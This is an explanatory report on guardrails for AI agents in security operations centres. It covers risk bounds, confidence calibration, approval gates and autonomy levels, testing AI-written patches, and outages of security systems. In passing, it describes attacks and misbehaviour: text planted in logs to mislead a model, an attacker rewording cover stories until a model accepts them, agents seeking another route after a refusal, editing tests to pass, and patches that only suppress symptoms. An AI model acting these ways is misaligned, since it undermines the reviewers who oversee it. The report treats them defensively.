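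*R* = *A* × *Q*,

where *A* is the share of alerts on which the system acts and *Q* is its error rate on those. A promise that *R* will not exceed 5% therefore allows a system that acts on 5% of alerts and is wrong every time. It also allows one that never acts.

Li proposes adding a minimum action rate. If the system must act on at least half of all alerts and *R* is at most 5%, its error rate when it acts is at most 10%. A team that buys or builds such a system should ask for both numbers.

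In tests with six models on three datasets, the measured risk stayed within its target in 90.3% of configurations, and the system labelled 83.4% of alerts correctly without help. But the task was easier than triage because every alert was a known attack of one of four kinds, so the system never had to decide whether an attack was happening.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Many systems skip the calibration step and use the model's own stated confidence. In one ALERT-BENCH case, AIDA's Strategist assigned 95% confidence to its verdict that seven mail logins from an internal address were an attack. The logins were harmless, but a rule that accepted any verdict with at least 90% confidence would have escalated them.

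A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan, Bien and colleagues, 2026) found that models are most overconfident on difficult tests and tend to be underconfident on easy ones. A single confidence threshold would therefore send analysts too many easy alerts and too few hard ones.

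A team can correct the scores by comparing past confidence with past accuracy. If alerts scored at 90% were correct only 70% of the time, software can relabel 90% as 70%. This assumes that new alerts resemble the old ones. The bounds from Hammar and colleagues and from Li depend on a similar assumption, and *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a shift between calibration and test data voids such a guarantee.

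*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B, a small language model, was right much less often on unfamiliar data than its confidence implied. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's raw scores by a constant, only partly fixed this, because one constant cannot lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs without also lowering it on familiar ones.

In a SOC, the inputs change whenever the company installs new software, the SIEM gets a new detection rule or the provider updates the model. Attackers also change them deliberately, and can keep rewording a cover story until the model confidently accepts it, as Canale's adaptive attacker did against flash-lite. The model's average accuracy on past cases it scored at 90% confidence is a poor guide to a case that an attacker has selected because the model gets it wrong.

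Code can detect some unfamiliar inputs without using the model's confidence. It can check whether the log template, the detection rule and the model version all appeared in the calibration data, and send the alert to a person if any did not. This would catch a new log format but would miss new deceptive content in a familiar field.

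## Human approval and levels of autonomy

Many of the guardrails described so far send difficult cases to a person. An approval gate holds an action until that person decides. It works only if the right actions reach it and the person checks them, and published tests suggest that reviewers often don't check.

### Which actions wait

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to sort actions. Deny rules block forbidden actions, allow rules let low-risk ones run, and everything else goes to a person for approval. Where an action belongs depends on how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. People have to decide how to sort the actions, and a policy engine can then enforce their decisions.

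Gibson (2026), in *Security teams can give AI more room to act*, reports how Sasha Slankamenac of the technology company Dariel would set an AI agent's authority in a SOC. The agent could gather evidence or isolate a single laptop with little or no approval. It would have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, affect more machines or change who has access to what, and some actions would be off limits. Slankamenac suggests that a company might accept mistakes in 1% or 2% of automatic actions and have staff reverse the mistaken ones by hand.

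Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, defines an action as reversible if the AI can undo every change in the same system, with the authority it already has and without a saved copy. Isolating a machine is reversible because the agent can reconnect it, but killing a process is not, because it destroys the process's memory, which may be the only evidence of an intrusion.

Reversible actions can still cause lasting harm, so Zeltser also asks whether someone can undo them before the damage spreads. Reconnecting the web server may take a minute, but the company loses sales until somebody notices the mistake.

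Waiting for approval also has a cost if the intrusion is real. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *C* the cost of a wrong isolation before somebody reverses it, and *D* the damage an intruder does while the request waits. With a reviewer who never makes mistakes, isolating at once is cheaper on average when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

The threshold is 10% for a laptop with *C* = 1 and *D* = 9, and 90% for a busy web server with *C* = 9 and *D* = 1. The same evidence might therefore justify isolating the laptop automatically but not the server. These values of *C* and *D* are invented, and a real team could only estimate them roughly.

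### A matrix row for the web server

Zeltser's matrix has one row for each workflow in which an AI's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Zeltser adapted its five levels of autonomy from those for self-driving cars, an approach that *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) had already applied to SOCs.

| Level | Who acts |
|---|---|
| L0, Manual | A person does all the work |
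| L1, Advisory | The AI recommends, and a person acts |
| L2, Supervised | The AI acts after a person approves |
| L3, Conditional | The AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions |
| L4, Independent | The AI acts alone, and a person audits the results |

An agent has a separate autonomy level for each class of action: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. In a summary for SANS, Zeltser calls the step from L2 to L3 the biggest jump in authority, because L3 is the first level at which the agent can act without someone approving each action.

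One of Zeltser's sample rows, with invented values, covers the isolation of machines and fits the web-server example:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Endpoint isolation, started by a detection |
| Autonomy | Read at L4, Write (isolating machines) at L2 |
| Accountable person | SOC manager; on-call incident response lead after hours |
| Gate | An analyst approves each isolation; the incident response lead approves any server or more than five workstations |
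| Remaining risk and safeguard | The AI could isolate a machine the business needs; every isolation pages the on-call lead, and the help desk can release the machine |
| Reasons to review the grant | Two false isolations in a quarter keep Write at L2; a quarter of accurate ones can justify L3 for high-confidence detections on up to five workstations |
| Expiry | The default date for the whole matrix |

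Under this row, the agent can investigate the suspicious request without approval. It can then propose isolating the web server, but the incident response lead has to approve because the target is a server. The SOC manager is accountable for the agent's actions during the day. At night the incident response lead is accountable for them, as well as approving the isolation. Promoting the agent to L3 would not change this case, because L3 would cover only workstations.

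Zeltser suggests matching the default expiry date to an existing cycle, such as the annual policy review. A major change to the model also reopens the grant for review. If a grant above L2 expires, it drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it.

If this row expired, somebody would have to approve every log query, while isolation, already at L2, would not change. Zeltser intends this inconvenience to encourage prompt renewal, but even at one query per alert, a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would need 10,000 approvals a day. Investigations would stall, or staff would approve queries without looking. A SOC could avoid this by warning the manager well before the expiry date and, if the row does expire, restricting the agent to a smaller set of logs.

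Promotion to L3 also requires a reliable record of accurate isolations. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. If a team counted every approved isolation as accurate, careless approvals would help the agent gain autonomy. The team should count only isolations that a later investigation confirmed.

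### What the approver needs to see

Approval prompts often contain too little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line, and some just ask whether to allow "this action".

Even reviewers who see the exact command may not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script, where approving the command also approves any code hidden in the script. The paper examined 290 reports of file incidents involving AI agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Of these, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts; some involved both.

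Before approving the isolation of the web server, the incident response lead would need:

- the original log entry and the firewall's record of the outgoing connection, each labelled with its source
- the exact command, with the server's permanent identifier and its importance in the inventory
- the effects, including which services would stop and which other systems depend on them
- the command that reconnects the server, who can run it, and how long it takes

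Ordinary code should collect these items, because a model's summary is not independent evidence. Planted text that misleads the model about the right action can also distort its explanation, since the model writes the explanation from input containing the same text. A wrong proposal can then come with an explanation as convincing as a right one's, as happened with the plausible false repairs in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments. One practitioner interviewed by Thurner and colleagues warned that a model can argue persuasively when it is wrong, and another warned that its source citations are not always reliable.

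Summaries can mislead even when no attacker is involved. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model's help took less effort and were easier to read. A summary can still help the approver find the relevant log entry, but it should appear alongside the evidence and be labeled as model-written.

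The raw log could also mislead the approver. An attacker could write in the User-Agent field that the request is part of an authorised security test, and a tired analyst may believe it. But unlike a model with access only to the logs, the analyst can phone the team that would have booked the test.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) examines how to tie an approval to an action's effects and show those effects on a trusted display. If the lead approves isolating the web server and its address then moves to another machine, the code should not isolate that machine. The paper warns that approval protects only against the effects listed in the prompt. If the prompt lists the website but not the payment service on the same server, the lead cannot weigh losing that service.

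In one test, the designs that tied approvals to effects completed all 97 harmless tasks, with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. This shows that the designs need not block ordinary work, but it is little evidence of how well people would use them, because simulated approvers answered the prompts.

When an analyst refuses an action, the refusal should also cover other actions with the same effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to reach their goal when someone denies a request. An agent that was refused permission to isolate a web server could propose a firewall rule that blocks all the server's traffic, and a different analyst might approve it. The approval prompt for the new request should therefore show the earlier refusal.

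### How often people approve dangerous actions

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic suggests that manual review can become habitual, a problem known as approval fatigue. The approval rate alone does not prove this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% of the commands were safe.

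A better test includes commands known to be dangerous. The website Hyrax reports that human testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic built the classifier and was explaining why it had made the classifier the default, so an independent test would be more convincing. The experiment used coding commands, which may be easier or harder to judge than a proposal to isolate a system.

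Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. This may mean they read plans more carefully than single commands, but they may also reject many plans because they want something else.

People did better in the preregistered experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When participants had to approve actions as they came up, they allowed 96 of the 238 (40.3%) that exceeded what the agent was supposed to do. That rate is still too high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 40.3% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval in three attempts would be 79%. Limiting repeated requests reduces the number of attempts but does not improve the decisions.

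Sending more actions to a person can even make a system less safe, according to the modelling in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026). Anthropic's test results can illustrate this. Suppose an agent proposes ten dangerous actions in a day:

- If every proposal goes to an analyst, and the dangerous ones arrive after many harmless ones, a 5% catch rate stops 0.5 of them on average.
- If a filter sends the analyst only five of the dangerous ones, early in a short session, a 17% catch rate stops 0.85.

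The filter helps if it picks out more than about 30% of the dangerous actions. But nearly all of the ten would still go ahead under either arrangement, so neither could be a system's main protection.

Careful reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports agreement of 0.52 among people who labeled 125 actions by hand, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A written rule about which services can be taken offline would make decisions more consistent than asking each analyst whether an isolation seems risky.

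Imperfect review changes the calculation about waiting. If the reviewer stops only a share *s* of wrong isolations, isolating at once becomes cheaper when

*p* > *sC* / (*sC* + *D*).

With *s* = 13.6%, the web server's threshold falls from 90% to about 55%, because waiting for approval now prevents few mistakes. But a team should try to improve the review before lowering its threshold.

### Evidence from SOCs

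Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in aviation, monitoring tasks and AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and notes that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

Evidence about SOC analysts is less direct. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 45 analysts at the security company eSentire who could use GPT-4 in their daily work between May 2023 and March 2024. The researchers classified all 3,090 usable queries by task. About 31% were about understanding or writing commands, and 22% were about writing and editing text. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries.

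Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts use the model to understand evidence but make the decisions themselves. However, the model had no access to the SOC's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it often could not have given a well-founded verdict. The analysts were also volunteers, and one wrote nearly a fifth of the queries. When analysts asked what a command did, the model often also pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested next steps, so they may have received more verdicts than they requested.

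More importantly, these analysts chose when to ask for help, whereas analysts at an approval gate are given a conclusion they did not request. The study did not measure whether the analysts' decisions were correct or how long those decisions took. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists a 2023 evaluation in which the tool HuntGPT cut investigation time by 37%, but analysts can also finish faster by checking less.

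The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks from language models, and a few admitted that they do not always verify the output. A SOC manager said that when the tool works well, people skip one review, then another, until the model makes decisions without anyone noticing. Others blamed time pressure, exhaustion and inexperience, and said that analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI. These are opinions from 25 people, not error rates, but a SOC could monitor the conditions they described.

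A SOC can measure how well its approval step works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and inserting deliberately wrong proposals that are blocked from taking effect. If people approve without checking, the agent has more autonomy than the policy states. In Zeltser's terms, isolation that the policy sets at L2 would operate at L3 or L4.

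Such a test needs enough cases, because a reviewer who caught all of 20 planted mistakes might still miss about one in seven in the long run. The planted mistakes should also arrive at busy times and late in a shift, since a test on a quiet morning would overstate the gate's reliability.

### Can approval keep up?

Some security leaders think human approval cannot keep up with modern attacks. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*, quotes Google Cloud's chief operating officer, who called a human in the loop "just too slow" for many defensive processes and said a breach can take as little as 30 seconds. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, also argues for responding at machine speed.

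The number of approval requests is another obstacle. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands. If a proper check took ten minutes, one analyst could complete 48 in an eight-hour shift. A thousand agents making one request a day each would occupy about 21 analysts full time.

IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at that conference called for human oversight of high-risk actions. Most of the practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study also wanted someone to verify a model's output before it takes effect, but they disagreed about automated response. One analyst considered it too risky, while another thought delay was worse because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

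The two sides partly agree. Slankamenac wants fast automatic containment but would still require approval for some actions and forbid others. People who insist on approval for high-risk actions can accept automatically isolating one laptop. The hard cases are urgent actions that could also do great damage, such as isolating the web server during an attack.

A team can sometimes avoid the choice by approving a smaller action in advance. Zeltser cites Rob Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix, a list of small, reversible actions that may run at machine speed, each with a named approver and a documented way to undo it. As with the compromised domain controller, the agent could immediately block the web server's unfamiliar outgoing connection and leave full isolation to the incident response lead.

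ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* proposes that people audit the rules that govern agents instead of each transaction. This uses their time better, but it assumes that they write good rules. In the permission-policy experiment's initial sample of 94 participants, those who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one by one. The rule-writing group had only 16 people, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points. Specialists in a SOC can test their rules first and might do much better.

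People who supervise agents from a distance also need a way to stop them. In a 2026 poll by the professional association ISACA, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do so within an hour, which is a long time if the agent is isolating healthy machines every few seconds.

### Official guidance

Non-binding government guidance from 2025 and 2026 favours human control of consequential decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate's 2025 guidance on SIEM and SOAR platforms treats automation as support for human incident responders, not a replacement. The joint 2026 guidance on agentic AI likewise recommends that people be able to step in.

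The advice for industrial systems is stricter because a mistake there can injure people. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the equipment that runs factories, power stations and water plants. It advises that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions there. It also advises operators to keep a person in the loop, remain responsible for safety, and ensure the process can continue safely if the AI fails.

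The same guidance warns that staff who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need during a failure. One analyst in Thurner and colleagues' study feared that a generation of SOC analysts might become unable to work without a model. Regular practice without the AI would help approvers keep the skills they need to recognise a wrong proposal.

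## Tests that AI-written patches must pass

Isolating the web server stops the intruder, but the server can't safely go back online until somebody fixes the flaw. A model can write that fix too. A patch is harder to judge than the decision to isolate a server because it affects how the program handles every later request, so teams run automated tests on it before a person approves it.

Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it stops the known attack and passes the project's tests. Many plausible patches turn out to be wrong.

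### What each check establishes

Testing usually starts from a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw. Further tests check whether the patch has side effects and whether the flaw can be triggered in other ways.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The code builds | The patch is valid code | Whether it fixes anything |
| The known triggering input no longer works | That route to the flaw is closed | Other routes to the same flaw |
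| Existing tests pass | The behaviour they cover still works | Behaviour that nobody wrote a test for |
| Fuzzing (automated trial of many odd inputs) finds no new crash | None of the inputs tried causes a crash | Untried inputs, and wrong results that don't cause a crash |
| A second analysis or a maintainer agrees | Another reader found no fault | Faults that both readers miss |

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass all the automated checks while the flaw stays reachable through another part of the program. An expert who works out the cause of the flaw can usually spot this, but that takes too long for a large backlog.

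A patch can also appear to pass a check that never ran. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) therefore classifies each replay of an attack as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. A timeout or failed build is inconclusive and earns the patch no credit. If it counted as blocked, the check would fail open, letting an untested patch pass.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) also requires that the attack work on the original program, fail on the patched one, and work again after the software removes the patch. This makes it less likely that something other than the patch stopped the attack. All 23 patches in a small trial passed, but the researchers relied on the AI worker's own record of the results and did not rerun the attacks.

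An agent could also pass by editing the tests. Iranmanesh and colleagues' software restores any attack file that the patching agent changes or deletes, and repository permissions can keep an agent from changing the project's own tests.

### A patch that checks the wrong boundary

Suppose the web server lets customers upload archives and unpacks them into the folder `/srv/upload`. Each file in an archive comes with its own path, which the program uses without checking. An attacker can write a file elsewhere on the server by giving it a path that leads outside the folder.

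A model patches this by working out where each file would end up and rejecting it unless the full path starts with `/srv/upload`. The checks then go as follows:

1. The program builds.
2. The known malicious archive tries to write `/srv/escape.txt`. This path doesn't start with `/srv/upload`, so the program rejects it.
3. The existing tests unpack ordinary archives to paths such as `/srv/upload/report.txt`, which still works.
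4. Nobody tests an archive that writes to `/srv/upload-backup/report.txt`. That path starts with the same 11 characters, so the program accepts it, although the file is in a different folder.

The patch needs to compare whole folder names, for example by requiring a slash after `upload`. Fuzzing could easily miss the mistake, because writing to the wrong folder doesn't crash the program and a random path is unlikely to lead to a neighbouring folder whose name starts the same way.

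People make this mistake too. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe the same faulty check in plexus-utils, a Java library. Its maintainers added the check in 2016 and corrected it more than nine years later.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours finding and patching flaws in real open-source software without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, and patched 43. DARPA calculated its 68% patch rate from all 63 planted flaws; the systems patched 80% of those they found.

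The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the competition database and counts 25, of which the teams patched 12.

A correct patch earned three to six points, depending on how quickly the team submitted it, while a triggering input earned one or two. The organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from every team, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the organisers also checked the patches by hand after the competition.

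Wrong answers reduced a team's score because the organisers multiplied its total for each challenge by an accuracy factor, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report. The penalty was mild. A team lost about 6% of its points on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong, and 13% if 60% were wrong. These figures match the fourth power of the error rate. Even so, the security company Theori would have finished second without the penalty.

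Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that 99 of the 202 patches counted (49%) were correct. Two teams, Theori and Fuzzing Brain, submitted 123 of the patches and made 89 of the 103 mistakes, mostly in bursts on one or two challenges. Of the other five teams' patches, 82% were correct. Team Atlanta, the winner, got 31 of 37 right. Shellphish, which fuzzed its patched programs for five minutes before submitting, got all 11 right, but with so few patches its true rate could be about 72%.

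Some of the wrong patches may have failed an automated test, so these figures don't show how often passing patches were wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured that separately by giving the 63 planted flaws to Claude Code with a model from early 2025. It produced 53 patches that passed every automated check, and expert reviewers judged 20 of them (38%) incorrect. A simpler patching agent did worse, with 26 wrong out of 57.

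Some of these patches stopped an infinite loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without fixing the cause. Another blocked a malicious archive but also rewrote the links inside harmless archives.

### Passing patches in 2026

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated this test in February with ten combinations of newer models and coding tools. The team reviewed all 630 results by hand. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, and about 20% of its passing patches were wrong. The weakest fixed about 36, with about 40% of its passing patches wrong. Each combination had only one run, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

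Of the 145 wrong patches, 55 changed the program's normal behaviour, 38 suppressed the symptom without fixing the cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak (a patch could have more than one fault). Testing only whether attacks still work would therefore miss the most common fault.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a suppressed symptom in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. The program crashed while running code that its compiler had prepared incorrectly. An agent added a check at the point of the crash. The known input no longer caused a crash, but similar inputs still could, and others silently produced wrong results.

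Shen and colleagues built 213 tasks in which the correct fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report. They tested each patch against additional inputs that trigger the flaw, then compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with the output of a version they had repaired themselves. Across 11 agents, 83.1% of patches on average blocked the known crash, but only 45.3% of tasks ended with a patch that passed every test. The tasks are probably harder than average because the researchers left out flaws that an agent could fix near the crash.

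The benchmark's method for finding more inputs that trigger a flaw would also be useful elsewhere. In ten minutes, fuzzing that started from the known input and followed its path through the program found a median of 33 new triggering inputs per flaw, compared with four for general fuzzing.

The output comparison is harder to reproduce because a team waiting for a patch has no correct version to compare it with. The team could use the vulnerable version instead, but then some differences would be intended. Without the output comparison, the average score would have been 8.1 points higher. The researchers reviewed patches from two agents and found that about 7% of those that passed all the checks still left the cause partly unfixed.

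Iranmanesh and colleagues have a second AI agent attack each patch. In 41 of 101 runs, it found a new way to exploit the flaw after the patch had blocked the original attack. The patching agent then had to block the new attack as well, for up to four rounds. This process blocked 84.7% of hidden attacks on average, compared with 78.1% for a single patching attempt. It cost $2.09 per flaw instead of $0.45, which is little compared with the cost of an expert's time.

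Two human reviewers, who did not know which model or method had produced a patch, rejected only one of the 99 patches that passed the automated checks. But only 76 of the 98 accepted patches blocked every hidden attack that the official fix blocks. The reviewers' checklist covered side effects and tampering with tests, but not other ways to reach the flaw.

| Source | Patches that passed | How the researchers judged them | Share wrong or incomplete |
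|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code with a 2025 model | 53 passed all automated checks | Expert review | 38% |
| Team Atlanta, ten combinations | Those that passed all automated checks | Expert review | About 20% to 40% |
| Shen and colleagues, best agent (Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol) | 207 blocked the known crash | Hidden inputs, output comparison and unit tests | 39% |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, after the attack rounds | 98 passed automated checks and review | Hidden attacks | 22% |

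The rows cover different flaws and define a pass differently, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Official fixes are also an imperfect standard. Iranmanesh and colleagues found apparent gaps in the official fixes for 40 of their 101 flaws, and maintainers have since closed 14 such gaps. An earlier study, cited in the vulnerability repair review *SoK* (2025), found that about 12% of security patches were defective, as 7% did not fully fix the flaw and 5% introduced a new one. That is lower than the rates in the table, but the patches and methods differ too much for a close comparison.

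AI-written patches do worse on complex flaws. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recent flaws that required changes in several places. Of the 6,080 patches analysed, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly, 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed other behaviour, and 53.9% left it open, added a new flaw, or both. These figures include any patches that would have failed ordinary tests. Results varied considerably between the six flaws, so the large number of patches doesn't make the average a reliable guide to other flaws.

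The clean-fix rate was 31% when the prompt contained correct guidance and 15% when the guidance was wrong. In an automated workflow, that guidance may come from an earlier AI step. A false diagnosis planted in an error log, like those in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, could therefore lead to a bad patch even if the patching agent never reads the attacker's text.

Figures from real projects often count only plausible patches. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz* reports plausible patches for 61% to 72% of past flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. If 20% to 40% of those patches were wrong, as in Team Atlanta's test, the agent would have correctly fixed between 37% and 58% of the flaws.

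### Choosing and reviewing a patch

A second model can help choose between patches. Team Atlanta collected patches that had passed the tests from several agents and had one model pick the best for each flaw. On flaws where at least one of the patches was wrong, this method nearly always did better than any single agent. Choosing from three candidates worked about as well as choosing from ten.

A maintainer may know things about the program that neither the tests nor the model captures. In Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, one function returns the length stated in a packet. An attacker can set that number to anything, but many of the agents' patches relied on it.

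Experts also disagree about whether patches are correct. In a study described in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, five developers per patch, and all five agreed on only 118. These developers did not maintain the programs, so the maintainers might have agreed more often.

A patch's supposed author can also influence reviewers. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four flaws. They then told the participants that a person had written one of the patches, although models had written both. Some participants switched to the "human" patch, but most ignored the label. A team could hide who wrote a patch until the reviewer has judged the code.

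In feedback to 1Password, Anthropic recommended verifying patches by running them as well as reading them, and keeping experts as the final reviewers. The reviewers should therefore receive both the code and the results of attacks on the patched program.

### Replaying old traffic through a new detection rule

Models can also write detection rules for a SIEM. A team can replay past attacks to see whether a new rule catches them, and past normal traffic to see how many false alarms it raises. The team needs both tests, because a rule with a misspelled field name matches nothing and so raises no false alarms.

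Suppose that after the attack on the web server, a model writes a rule that looks for the exact User-Agent text the attacker used. The rule passes both tests because it catches the recorded attack and matches no normal traffic, but the attacker can evade it by changing one word. As with patches, a team can test for this by having another model vary the attack and checking that each variant still works as an attack.

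A rule can also pass even though it is too broad. In the main recording, for example, the ALERT-BENCH rule for "400" errors matched only attacks, but it would raise false alarms on most networks.

If a rule raises no false alarms in a replay of *n* independent past requests, its true false alarm rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or three per million for a million requests. This assumes that future requests come from the same mix as the old ones. A new version of the company's mobile app could put text that matches the rule in every request it sends, and replaying old requests would not have revealed the problem.

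Attackers can also learn which requests the server blocks and send different ones, so later attacks depend partly on the rule itself. A team can write the rule using older attacks and test it on more recent ones. This at least measures how well the rule handles changes that have already happened.

The team can then run the rule on live traffic in log-only mode, as with generated policy rules. This exposes false alarms caused by recent changes, but it reveals a missed attack only if something else detects the attack.

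## Inputs that make the guardrail or the workflow stop

A new detection rule can miss attacks or raise false alarms, but it can also crash the program that runs it, which is worse. Other inputs make a model refuse to answer or hang until a timer expires, or they fill a queue faster than anyone can empty it. The system's design determines whether a security check that stops working lets activity through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed). The harm usually falls on the organisation under attack if the check fails open, and on the people trying to use the system if it fails closed.

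Three large outages at security companies show how an input can stop a guardrail or workflow. Only one involved AI, and the failure there was in ordinary code rather than in the model's judgement.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches company computers for attacks. CrowdStrike sends it new detection rules without updating the program. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of one type of rule listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the tests and the first few rules of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never read it.

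On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule with a real condition in that field. A program called the Content Validator had compared the rule with the definition and passed it. The sensor then tried to read a value that did not exist. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) states that the company withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, which protected only the machines that had not yet received it. It took until 29 July for about 99% of sensors to come back online. In *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), CrowdStrike thanks its customers and partners for working around the clock on the repairs. The machines had failed closed, so customers lost the use of them and then did much of the work of restoring them.

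CrowdStrike describes these rules as separate from the sensor's AI detection. A SOC could make the same mistake with a model's proposals if the validator and the code that isolates machines used different versions of the schema. To catch this, a test has to run a proposal with a realistic value in every field through the code that will carry it out.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare, whose firewall logs were exploited in the GhostJacking attack, carries traffic for many websites. One of its filters is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model's settings include a file of "features" (the traits it considers), which Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes to keep up with new bots.

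In its outage report, Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The new file exceeded the software's fixed limit of 200 features, which was well above the roughly 60 in normal use.

The file had different effects on the two versions of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles each request. The newer version crashed and returned error pages, so it failed closed. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots turned away real visitors, while customers who didn't use them noticed nothing. Returning zero is arguably the worse design, because a customer's rule could not distinguish a zero caused by a broken model from a real score indicating a bot.

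The main disruption lasted about three hours. Cloudflare first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing. This happened because only some database servers had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's own bot check, which was also down. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts and automatic retries slowed the dashboard for almost another hour.

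ThousandEyes (2025) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected. A SOC that used their models for triage could therefore have lost AI triage because of a fault in another company's guardrail.

A website owner could restore service by routing traffic around Cloudflare, but this would turn a closed failure into an open one, because the site would be online without Cloudflare's firewall. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for organisations to ask afterwards, including who approved such emergency changes and whether there is a plan to undo them.

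### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

The second Cloudflare outage began with an urgent change to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular web framework. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request in memory for inspection, and staff were raising that amount from 128 KB to 1 MB (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle the larger size, so staff turned it off with a stop switch designed for rules that cause problems.

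Staff had used this switch before, but never on an "execute" rule, which runs another set of rules. The switch skipped the rule correctly, but later code still tried to read the rule's results and failed because there were none. This bug had been in the code for many years. The change reached the whole network within seconds, and websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. This was again a closed failure that harmed the websites and their visitors, but it involved no AI.

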